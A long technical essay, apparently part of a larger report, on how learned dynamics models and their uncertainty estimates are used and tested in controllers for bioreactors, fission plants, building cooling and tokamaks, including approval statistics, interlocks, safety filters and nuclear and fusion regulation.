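Manufacturers make many chemicals in batches, filling a reactor, running it for hours or days, and then emptying it. Conditions change throughout the batch, so predictive control needs a good model. Bradford, Imsland and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes*, cite an estimate that building this model can take up to 80% of the work of setting up a predictive controller. They replaced that model with Gaussian processes fitted to between 50 and 100 measurements.

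The test case was a simulated tank of cyanobacteria that produce a blue pigment. A batch lasts 240 hours, and every 20 hours the controller sets the light intensity and the inflow of nitrate. Nitrate must stay below 800 milligrams per litre throughout and end below 150, and the pigment may not exceed 11 milligrams per gram of biomass. The allowed risk of breaking at least one of these limits during a batch is 10%.

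The team set the margins as follows:

1. Fit a separate Gaussian process to each of the three state variables: biomass, nitrate and pigment.
2. Draw 1,000 possible plants from these Gaussian processes by trajectory sampling, so that each plant's errors persist through the batch.
3. Run the controller on every sampled plant without margins. It plans with the mean prediction only, but it measures the state and plans again at each step.
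4. For each limit and each step, find the value that 90% of the runs stay below. Subtract the value from a run in which every mean prediction comes true. The difference is a first guess at the margin.
5. Multiply all the first guesses by one common factor and run the 1,000 plants again. Adjust the factor over 16 rounds until enough runs respect every limit from start to finish.
6. Use the final margins on the real plant.

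In step 5, "enough" means 99% confidence that at least 90% of possible plants would stay within the limits. With 1,000 runs, about 920 have to succeed.

The procedure avoids two problems that simpler margins have. It counts whole batches, so nobody has to divide the risk among steps. It also includes the controller's reactions to unexpected problems, which keep the trajectories closer together than a fixed plan would.

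| Model | Average nitrate margin (mg per litre) | Sampled runs that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 measurements | 206 | about 0% |
| 60 measurements | 34 | 9% |
| 100 measurements | 39 | 7% |
| 50 measurements, updated during the batch | 54 | 7% |

Without margins, nearly all the sampled runs broke a limit in the last three cases. This is expected, because the best plan runs right up to the limits, where even a small error causes a violation. Using the model with 50 measurements was safe but yielded over 30% less pigment. Updating the model after each new measurement removed most of that loss.

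Bradford and colleagues measured these violation rates on plants sampled from their model, so the rates show only how well the margins work if the model is right. They state that their guarantee holds only if the Gaussian process describes the uncertainty correctly. They also ran the controllers on the plant's true equations. In the runs they show, the controllers with margins stayed within the limits, while those without let nitrate exceed its limit by up to 50 milligrams per litre. They give no violation rate for the true plant.

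According to the paper, none of the 1,000 plants sampled from the model with 50 measurements broke a limit, even without margins, so the search for a factor in step 5 failed. Yet the same controller without margins exceeded the nitrate limit when run on the true equations. If both statements are right, the model was overconfident, and its samples did not reveal this.

The separate Gaussian processes also treat errors in pigment and biomass as independent, although one of the limits depends on the ratio of the two.

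A penalty on uncertain states helped when the data followed a few past trajectories instead of covering the whole range evenly. It reduced the average nitrate margin from 36 to 23 milligrams per litre. Even without margins, the penalised controller stayed within the nitrate limit on the true equations, while the unpenalised one exceeded it by 50 milligrams per litre. The penalty slightly reduced the amount of pigment produced.

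The plant is slow enough to leave plenty of time for computing. Each decision took 0.05 to 0.14 seconds, and all 16 rounds of setting the margins took roughly 2.5 to 7 hours. On these figures, the margins could be recalculated between two decisions, although Bradford and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding to do during a batch. Data are harder to get than computing time. If every measurement came from a real 20-hour step, collecting 60 of them would take 50 days.

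### Later work on batch processes

A trained policy can replace the planner. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) trains one on trajectories sampled from a Gaussian process. The controlled process is of the same type and has 12 control intervals.

*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) calculates its margins from a formula instead of counting runs:

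margin = ξ · √((1 − δ)/δ) · σ,

where δ is the allowed risk and ξ is a factor between 0 and 1. With ξ = 1, the margin is large enough for an error distribution of any shape, provided that its mean and σ are right. For a 1% risk it is 9.95σ, compared with 2.33σ for a Gaussian. Such a wide margin would also absorb a lot of overconfidence. If the true spread were twice the predicted one, the margin would still cover almost five true standard deviations.

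But controllers with such margins stay far from their limits and perform poorly, so the paper tunes ξ downwards. Setting ξ to 0.23 would give the Gaussian margin again. Once ξ is below 1, the formula no longer guarantees the chosen risk, and the controller's safety depends on the simulated runs the engineers used for tuning.

In a slug flow crystalliser, crystals grow inside separate plugs of liquid that move along a tube. *Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models* (2025) trains neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of this process and estimates their uncertainty in two ways. One corrects predicted quantiles with a conformal method, and the other treats the weights in the network's last layer as random. The controller then plans for a branching tree of possible scenarios. The method ran fast enough for real-time use,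 but was again tested only in simulation.

### Fission plants

Nuclear power stations have taken up AI quickly, but not to run the reactor. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that nearly all 94 US reactors were offered AI in 2026 and that most accepted. The main products are assistants that search technical records and help with paperwork. *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the head of one supplier, Atomic Canyon, doesn't expect AI to make operating decisions even in the long term.

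*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) traces neural-network controllers for reactors back to at least the 1990s. Several recent studies report that reinforcement learning follows power changes better than a conventional controller with fixed settings. *Agentic Physical AI* argues that a model used for control must propose actions that remain safe over time, not just produce plausible estimates.

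Speed is one reason to use a learned model. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) describes a controller for a simulated pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor. The controller chooses 144 values at each step to limit power oscillations along the height of the core and reduce liquid waste. Its learned model runs 100 to 500 times faster than the physics solver. The optimiser problem also arises here, although engineers know the plant's physics well. Small networks of two common types failed to capture the reactor's slow dynamics, even after tuning, and led the search to poor actions.

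Some work uses uncertainty estimates directly to choose actions. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) describes a model that predicts the temperature at the centre of the fuel, with an uncertainty estimate, for every available response to a fault, so the controller can compare the responses before picking one. The review also describes a network that predicts how a plant will respond to a burst steam generator tube and estimates the uncertainty of its prediction.

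Hardware tests are less advanced. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) used an electrically heated loop with no nuclear fuel. In one steady-state test, the learned model overestimated the heating power by 6.6% and underestimated the electric power by 42%. It also underestimated the heater temperature, the one most relevant to safety, predicting 362.8 kelvin when the true value was 366.2.

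The paper describes the temperature errors as acceptable given that the sensors are accurate to about 1 kelvin. But the heater was hotter than predicted by more than three times that amount, and underpredicting its temperature is the dangerous kind of error. A single test cannot show how often such errors occur or how large they can get, and designing a controller would require knowing both.

The most advanced project, described in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026), connected physics-based and learned models to Purdue University's research reactor, the first in the US licensed for fully digital controls. The system estimated the reactor's state and made short-term forecasts over a full operating cycle, and its predictions agreed well with measurements. The models can also recommend actions through a two-way link, but the team describes the results as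 groundwork for evaluating autonomous control.

Theos and colleagues include uncertainty estimates among 12 requirements for such systems, because operators need to know how far to trust a forecast. Of six other university projects they list, three provide uncertainty estimates and none has two-way communication with the plant. Most projects use simulated or unsynchronised data, since live data from a reactor are hard to get.

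Automation itself is moving faster. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that Purdue's engineers were the first in the US to adjust a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a $60 million partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy that aims to automate reactor control at national laboratories.

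Automatic control can also work without a learned model. *GURU* (2026) presents a simulated controller for a 100-kilowatt microreactor that plans with simplified physics equations, which are already fast enough. A fission reactor's power follows a few well-understood equations, so its designers need a learned model less than tokamak designers do.

### Cooling systems

DeepMind (2018) described a system that directly controls the cooling of Google's data centres. The system estimates a confidence level for each of billions of possible actions being good, and discards those with low confidence. It checks the remaining actions against the operators' safety limits, and the local control system checks the chosen instructions again. ITOps Times also lists continuous monitoring and automatic failover among the system's eight safety mechanisms.

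A later trial in commercial buildings provides far more detail. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller called BCOOLER on two real chiller plants, which supply cold water for air conditioning. One served a university, the other a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER does the following:

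1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings that comply with fixed rules.
2. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each combination. For 24 quantities with limits, such as water temperature, they predict the highest or lowest value over the next 15 minutes.
3. It discards any combination for which the average prediction plus one standard deviation of the ten networks crosses an upper limit (and likewise for lower limits).
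4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of steps it favours uncertain but promising options, so that it can learn from them.
5. If no combination is left, it hands control back to the building's ordinary rule-based controller.

The ordinary controller also takes over if BCOOLER breaks a limit by more than a tolerated amount, and staff can switch BCOOLER off at any time.

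These networks predict the most extreme value over 15 minutes instead of the next state, so they are not strictly dynamics models. Like Chung's 200-millisecond plasma forecasts, their predictions do not require rollouts.

Each trial lasted three months, and BCOOLER and the ordinary controller mostly ran on alternate days. Adjusted for weather and cooling demand, BCOOLER's energy use was about 9% lower at one site and 13% lower at the other. It stayed within the limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller.

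This is good evidence for the whole system but weak evidence for its uncertainty estimates. Even with Gaussian errors and a correct σ, a margin of one standard deviation leaves a 16% risk of crossing the limit. As in the HL-3 ensemble, σ also leaves out randomness in the plant, and a search among 100,000 options tends to pick ones whose predictions are too optimistic (the optimizer's curse). The margin was good enough because the buildings could tolerate small violations. Luo and colleagues did not have time to test versions without particular features, so nobody knows how much the margin contributed.

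*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out that the evidence comes from two field experiments, not a lasting, widespread rollout.

### Accurate predictions that ignored the controls

In the trials, the first networks also learned to ignore some settings and predict from the state alone, because the building's usual controller had hardly varied those settings. A controller could not use these networks to compare actions. An ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem because their predictions of past data still looked accurate.

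Luo and colleagues therefore tested the networks on relationships that engineers already knew, such as how energy use should change if the chilled water is half a degree Fahrenheit warmer. They selected the inputs more carefully and eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the ordinary controller. Tokamak records could have the same weakness wherever operators have always used similar settings, and good calibration on past shots would not reveal it.

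The plants also changed during the trials. Chillers lose efficiency over months as dirt builds up, and their efficiency jumps after a cleaning. Temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. The team retrained the networks every day to account for these changes.

### How well a building model knows its own errors

Ding, An and colleagues (2024) examined the uncertainty estimates more closely in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control*, using a simulated office building with five zones. They began with an ensemble of neural networks trained on more than three years of data. Its error averaged only 0.29°C but exceeded 1°C whenever a zone was hotter than 32°C, which rarely happened in the data. Large errors also came in runs. In 68% to 89% of cases, an error above 2°C directly followed another, which is more evidence against treating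 errors as independent.

Their own controller, CLUE, uses a Gaussian process and needs only seven days of data from the building, because it first learns the kernel from other buildings. It discards every plan whose first action has an uncertainty above a threshold. If no plan remains, the building's rule-based controller takes over. Compared with the ensemble, CLUE reduced comfort violations by 12% on average and used a similar amount of energy. The improvement came from the uncertainty check, since CLUE did worse than the ensemble without it.

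Ding and colleagues counted how often the Gaussian process flagged predictions that were wrong by more than 1°C. In Pittsburgh in July, it caught 99.9% of them. Only 5.6% of its warnings were justified, but large errors were rare and the false alarms affected only about 4% of all predictions. In January it missed about a third of the large errors. Such misses are tolerable in an office, but a single one might end a plasma that is near a pressure limit.

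### Why practice differs from fusion

| Plant | Time between decisions | Data | Cost of a failure | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak | 1 to 25 milliseconds in the models described | Thousands of shots, few near the limits | A lost experiment on a small machine, serious damage on a large one | A ramp-down, which is itself risky |
| Batch bioreactor | 20 hours | 50 to 100 measurements | Probably a spoiled batch | Manual control, or ending the batch |
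| Fission plant | Seconds to hours, depending on the task | Long records of normal operation, very few of accidents | Possibly a release of radioactive material | Emergency shutdown, but the fuel still needs cooling |
| Building cooling | 5 to 15 minutes | About 10,000 examples a month | Discomfort and wasted energy | The ordinary controller |

BCOOLER's advantage over the DIII-D teams was that it could try uncertain actions on the real plant and learn from them every day. The amount of data explains little of the difference between them, since BCOOLER started with less than a year of records, many of them uninformative, whereas the DIII-D teams had up to 18,000 shots.

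The time available for each decision explains more of the difference between these systems. BCOOLER has about a minute to compare 100,000 options, while a controller on DIII-D must decide within 20 milliseconds. But the controller could still use an ensemble to check the action that a fast, pre-trained policy chooses, so the time limit doesn't rule out rejecting uncertain actions.

The fallback is probably the main obstacle to doing so. A building's ordinary controller has usually run the plant for years, and temperatures change slowly enough for it to take over before anything goes wrong. Tokamaks have conventional controllers too, but a plasma close to a limit may be lost before one can stabilise it, and switching controllers can itself disturb the plasma, as happened on HL-3. An uncertainty check would have to give a warning while the plasma was still far enough from the limit for the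 conventional controller to stabilise it.

Fission power stations have a dependable way to stop the chain reaction, and many of their control tasks leave time for calculation. Learned models still don't control them, most likely because a failure could be so serious and because engineers can already model the physics well. Smaller tokamaks can survive a disruption, so teams can test learned policies on them with rough uncertainty estimates or none. ITER can withstand few disruptions and has no equally dependable way to shut down, so neither the tests on small tokamaks nor the cooling work is a good precedent for it.

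## Deciding whether the controller may run

Somebody has to accept or refuse a learned controller before it takes over a plant. On a large tokamak, that person will have few runs to judge by. These can expose a bad controller, but hundreds would be needed to show that the controller is good. Much of the decision therefore depends on protections that still work when the learned model is wrong.

### Six tests

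It makes sense to start with the tests that cost least and can't harm the plant. The first three tests in this table need only recorded data.

| Test | Data | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration near the limits | Held-back shots with a forecast close to a limit | Outcomes exceed the quantile that sets the safety margin too often |
| Joint calibration | The same shots | Each variable passes separately, but intervals for the quantity that the limit applies to contain too few outcomes |
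| Calibration over the full planning horizon | Rollouts with the recorded actions | Coverage falls as rollouts get longer, or errors keep the same sign |
| Runs under the new policy | New shots, with forecasts written down beforehand | The plant keeps ending up closer to the limit than forecast |
| Injected faults | A simulator, then the plant at low energy | The controller keeps pushing towards a limit, or the fallback takes over too late |
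| Staged operation | Routine runs with growing authority | Protection systems step in more often after an increase in authority |

If a controller sets its margin with the model's 95% quantile, about three of 60 independent shots with forecasts close to the β_N limit should have outcomes above that quantile. With a calibrated model, seven or more would exceed it only 3% of the time, so seven is a good reason to refuse to let the controller run. Six or fewer is much weaker evidence for letting it run. If the model's σ were two-thirds of the true value, each outcome would have a 14% chance of exceeding the quantile instead of 5%, yet the test would still produce six or fewer about a quarter of the time.

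The joint test should use the exact quantity that a limit applies to, such as the Greenwald fraction. For a policy trained in simulation, the planning horizon is the length of its training shots. A model that passes the test over 10 steps may still fail it over 200.

None of this shows how accurate the model will be in the states that the new policy steers the plasma into, so the team needs new shots. A bias towards optimism should show up within a few shots. If the forecasts are right on average, the plasma should end up closer to the limit than forecast in about half the shots, and the chance of this happening in all of the first five is only 3%.

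A simulator can replace some of these runs, but only if it is independent of the model under test. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, makes this point about any learned model used to judge a policy, and adds that the simulated conditions must cover the real ones. The first DIII-D rotation study did not meet the independence requirement, because it scored the policy in the same networks that trained it.

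In an example from the same survey, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden behind something else, so its model predicts a clear path. The planner picks that path, and a short delay leaves the robot no time to stop. This can happen without any component failing completely. Engineers should therefore test combinations of moderate faults, such as a frozen density reading with a late measurement and a weak heating beam. They should also score the controller separately on each fault, because an average over all runs can hide that it fails whenever a particular beam does.

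Staged operation could begin with the new controller only recommending actions. This tests the software and its timing, but the old controller still determines which states the plant reaches. The new controller could then adjust settings within a narrow band, use the full range at low plasma current, and finally run at higher currents. Runs without failures at one stage are only partial evidence that the next will be safe, because serious failures may occur only at higher currents. Retraining the model or repairing the reactor wall makes earlier results less relevant.

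### What a small number of runs can prove

If a controller fails in a share p of independent runs, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

By this formula, the failure rate could still be as high as 45% after five successes in five runs, and it takes 299 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%. Those runs would take about 75 hours of machine time at the pace of the DIII-D tearing-mode experiment.

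Refusing to let a controller run takes far less evidence than approving it. A controller that fails in 1% of runs has only a 4.9% chance of failing at least once in its first five, so a single failure that early is a reason to doubt a claimed rate of 1%.

The team can allow for some failures if it fixes the number of runs in advance:

| Failures allowed | Runs to show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
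|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These tests also reject many good controllers. One that fails in 0.5% of runs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. A controller would need a failure rate of 0.1% to pass about three times out of four.

A team may be tempted to adjust something after each failure and restart its count of clean runs. Restarting is right if the adjustment fixed the cause, but if it changed nothing, the team is only waiting for a lucky streak. A controller with a 5% failure rate has about a 73% chance of producing 59 clean runs in a row somewhere in its first 500. Whoever decides should therefore ask for the results of every run since the project began, with the reason for each restart.

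Measuring how close each run came to the limit gives more information than counting failures. If the peak β_N in each run follows a normal distribution, 20 runs are enough to show a crossing rate below 1%, provided the average peak is at least 3.3 standard deviations below the limit. If the limit is 3.0 and the peaks average 2.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the average is 3.75 standard deviations below the limit and the controller passes. With only five runs, the average would have to be at least 5.7 standard deviations below the limit.

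This shortcut works for ordinary variation in a plasma but not for rare events of a different kind. Twenty shots with working heating beams provide no information about a beam failure, even if every shot stayed far from the limit.

### Interlocks and fallback controllers

A hard interlock is a fixed rule, often in separate hardware, that shuts the plant down or limits an actuator when a measurement crosses a set value. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024), calls this automation and distinguishes it from autonomy, where a system responds to situations nobody programmed it for. An interlock is simple enough for engineers to analyse completely.

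An interlock must trip before the plant reaches the limit, to leave time for the sensors and actuators to respond. If β_N can rise by 2 per second and they need 50 milliseconds in total, an interlock that protects a limit of 3.0 must trip at 2.90. The controller in the first β_N example, which aimed for 2.84 with a correct σ of 0.10, would trip it 27% of the time. To keep trips down to 1%, it would have to aim for 2.67. If its σ were half the true value, it would aim for 2.78 instead and trip the interlock 12% of the time. The interlock would protect the machine in both cases, but the wrong σ would shut the plant down about 12 times as often as intended.

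Interlocks can't help when the plant changes faster than they can act, or when the sensor they read is wrong. If the controller and the interlock share a pressure sensor that reads too low, the controller pushes the pressure up and the interlock never trips.

A fallback controller takes over from the learned controller while the plant keeps running. It should be simple and have a long record on the plant, and it must be able to handle any state the learned controller might leave the plant in. Its record may not cover those states, because learned controllers are often used to run the plant where the old controller couldn't. The team should therefore force handovers at random moments during the staged runs, including some near the limits.

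The nuclear regulators CNSC, ONR and NRC list questions that a plan for handovers should answer, including who or what detects that the AI should hand over control and when the AI may take it back. They also warn that operators who see a system work well for a long time may stop checking it, which would make them an ineffective backup. On a tokamak that needs a decision every 20 milliseconds, no operator could check individual actions.

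### Safety filters and shared errors

A common design of safety filter changes the policy's action as little as possible. It chooses the action a that minimises

‖a − a_policy‖², subject to μ(s, a) + z · σ(s, a) ≤ L,

where s is the plant's state, L the limit, μ and σ the predicted mean and standard deviation, and z the factor for the accepted risk.

If the filter's μ and σ come from the model used to train the policy, the filter has the same errors as that model. Suppose the policy's next action is to increase heating, and the model predicts a β_N of 2.85 with a σ of 0.05. To keep the risk of crossing the limit of 3.0 below 1%, the filter checks that μ + 2.33σ is under 3.0. The result is 2.97, so it allows the action. If the true mean is 2.95 and the true σ is 0.10, the risk is 31%. The optimizer's curse makes such mistakes more likely, because training can favor actions whose risk the model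 underestimates.

Suppose a controller gets into a dangerous state in 1% of shots and the filter misses 1% of dangerous states. If the two failures are independent, both happen in one shot in 10,000. If the controller and filter share a model, and the filter therefore misses half of the dangerous states, both happen in one shot in 200. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn of such common-mode failures in systems whose parts share data and internal representations.

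A filter can avoid relying on the learned model by using simple physics equations, or a rule such as LoSBO's limit on how much β_N can rise per megawatt. Either will probably block some safe actions. Training a second network on the same shots is a weaker solution, because both networks lack data in the same places.

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort safety requirements into three levels, from weakest to strongest: penalties, chance constraints, and hard constraints, which the controller must always respect. They point out that any guarantee depends on its assumptions. A filter designed to respect a limit under every disturbance up to a certain size gives a hard guarantee only while disturbances stay within that size. Anyone considering a "guaranteed safe" filter therefore needs to know how that size was chosen. If engineers estimated it from past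 shots, the filter needs the same tests as the model.

### Disruption mitigation

The last protection system on a large tokamak is designed for use when the plasma is presumed lost. ITER's will shatter frozen pellets of hydrogen and neon and fire the fragments into the plasma, so that it radiates its heat away evenly. This can prevent much of the melting, but a mitigated disruption can still produce beams of runaway electrons, and it probably counts toward the limited number of disruptions the machine is designed to withstand.

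Mitigation would also have to work extremely reliably. ARC's designers allow for one disruption a day. At that rate, if a power plant's mitigation worked 99% of the time, three or four disruptions a year would still hit the wall at full strength.

If the alarm that triggers mitigation relies on the same dynamics model as the controller, the model error that caused the control problem may also delay the alarm. An alarm that is too sensitive is also harmful, because it triggers mitigation that destroys plasmas that might have survived.

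### What regulators ask

The 2024 paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC sets out principles and is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance. It sorts AI systems into four groups by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy they have. Control and protection algorithms optimised by AI can fall into the most demanding group, where a failure could significantly affect safety and people may not have time to check the output. In that group, either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to limit the effects of its failure.

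The regulators doubt that anyone can currently show that the AI will work properly. They write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. Repeated tests without a failure limit the plausible failure rate under the conditions tested, but the low rates that safety equipment may need would require an impractical number of tests. Showing a rate below one failure in 10,000 demands would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. The regulators also note that if a system keeps learning, earlier confirmation of its performance can quickly become out of date.

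Their advice is therefore mostly about the equipment around the AI. They favour the simplest technology that will do the job, several independent layers of protection, and conventional systems that limit the AI's inputs and outputs. If every output that can get through is safe, the AI's reliability matters much less. They say that for some uses the consequences of failure may be so serious that AI would be very hard to justify.

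Operators may need displays of the AI's uncertainty and alarms for questionable performance. Such a display is useful only if the model's uncertainty estimates are calibrated. An overconfident model would show a narrow uncertainty band, reassuring operators when they should be worried.

The three agencies have continued to work on the subject. A December 2024 briefing on the paper, published by the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024), included an item on proposed joint activities, and the NRC has announced a sixth workshop on AI in nuclear applications on its *AI Workshops* page.

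US rules for fusion machines focus more on radioactive material than on plasma stability. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to license the machines under its rules for byproduct material, which also cover industrial radiation sources, instead of its rules for reactors. NRC's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines*, a rule proposed in February 2026, justifies this decision on the grounds that fusion reactions stop on their own when something goes wrong, and that the machine then needs no active cooling to contain its radioactive material. The agency expects a credible accident to give a person offsite a dose below 1 rem (10 millisieverts). An applicant who can't show that the dose would stay below this level has to provide an emergency plan.

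The proposed rule would require applicants to provide:

- a general description of the machine
- a summary of the operating and emergency procedures for radiation safety
- the organisation responsible for radiation safety
- the training programme
- the inspection and maintenance programmes
- the method for keeping an inventory of radioactive material

No item on this list requires a disruption rate or evidence about the plasma controller. The stated focus of the NRC's draft guidance is likewise controlling, confining and shielding radioactive material, and the access-control interlocks it describes keep people out of high-radiation areas. *Building the fusion energy rulebook*, an article in Nuclear Engineering International, counts the thermal shock from a disruption among the ordinary hazards of large energy plants.

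The controller could still become a licensing question, because the NRC can ask for more information about any application and attach conditions to a licence. The NRC notes that energetic contact between the plasma and the wall may create dust containing tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen used as fuel, and other radioactive material. A disruption is an extreme case of such contact. The amounts could be large, since ITER expects to hold up to 4 kilograms of tritium, although US companies have told the NRC that they expect to need much less.

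As of late 2026, the federal rule is still a proposal. The public comment period ended in May, and the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental organisation, doesn't expect the final version until 2027. The law sets a deadline of 31 December 2027 for the final rule.

Tennessee has moved faster, and in June it became the first state with its own framework for fusion machines, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026). In September it issued a commercial fusion licence to Type One Energy, as Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026) reports. That licence sets no precedent for controlling disruptions, because the company is developing a stellarator, which needs no large plasma current and largely avoids disruptions.

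Artigues and colleagues expect regulators to eventually certify the safety of fusion power plants, and warn that purely data-driven control could be difficult to verify. They see an advantage in model-based controllers because control theory offers proofs of their stability and robustness. But under the proposed US rule, a machine could apparently meet the radiation requirements even if its controller damages it. Deciding whether to trust the controller would then fall mainly to the plant's owner, and perhaps its insurers.

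### Whether outer protection is enough

There is a good case for relying on outer protection and treating the model's uncertainty estimates as a bonus. Engineers already have methods and standards for analysing interlocks. There are too few shots to check a 99.9% quantile near a limit, so a safety case built on that quantile would rest on an assumption. Outer protection also covers faults unrelated to uncertainty, such as the software fault in the TCV experiment. The trials in commercial buildings took this approach, using rough error bars inside a system of fixed rules with a dependable fallback.

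Calibration matters because protection systems can fail too. The rate of serious damage is the rate at which the controller needs protection, multiplied by the chance that protection fails when needed. If protection fails once in 100 demands and the controller needs it in 1% of shots, damage occurs once in 10,000 shots. If the model's σ is half the true value, the controller needs protection in 12% of shots, and damage occurs about once in 830.

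CNSC, ONR and NRC give a similar example from fission. An AI system recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine, the turbine trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor. The AI does not act on the reactor directly, but the extra trips put more demand on the reactor's safety systems, which the regulators say should not be unduly stressed.

Emergency shutdowns can also cause problems even when every interlock works perfectly. Artigues and colleagues note that unexpected shut-offs may be acceptable in an experiment but not in a power plant. If a tenth of emergency shutdowns on a large tokamak ended in a disruption, a controller that tripped its interlocks in 12% of shots would cause disruptions in 1.2% of shots, more than the roughly 1% that ITER's planners consider tolerable.

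On a small tokamak, the case for outer protection is stronger, because the machine survives a disruption and a false trip wastes only one shot. ITER or a power plant would need both outer protection and evidence that the model's error bars are sound. On these machines, fixed interlocks and an independent filter should set the boundaries from the first day, and the controller should stay well inside them. The owner could then reduce the safety margin step by step, but only as far as new shots near the limit support the error bars.
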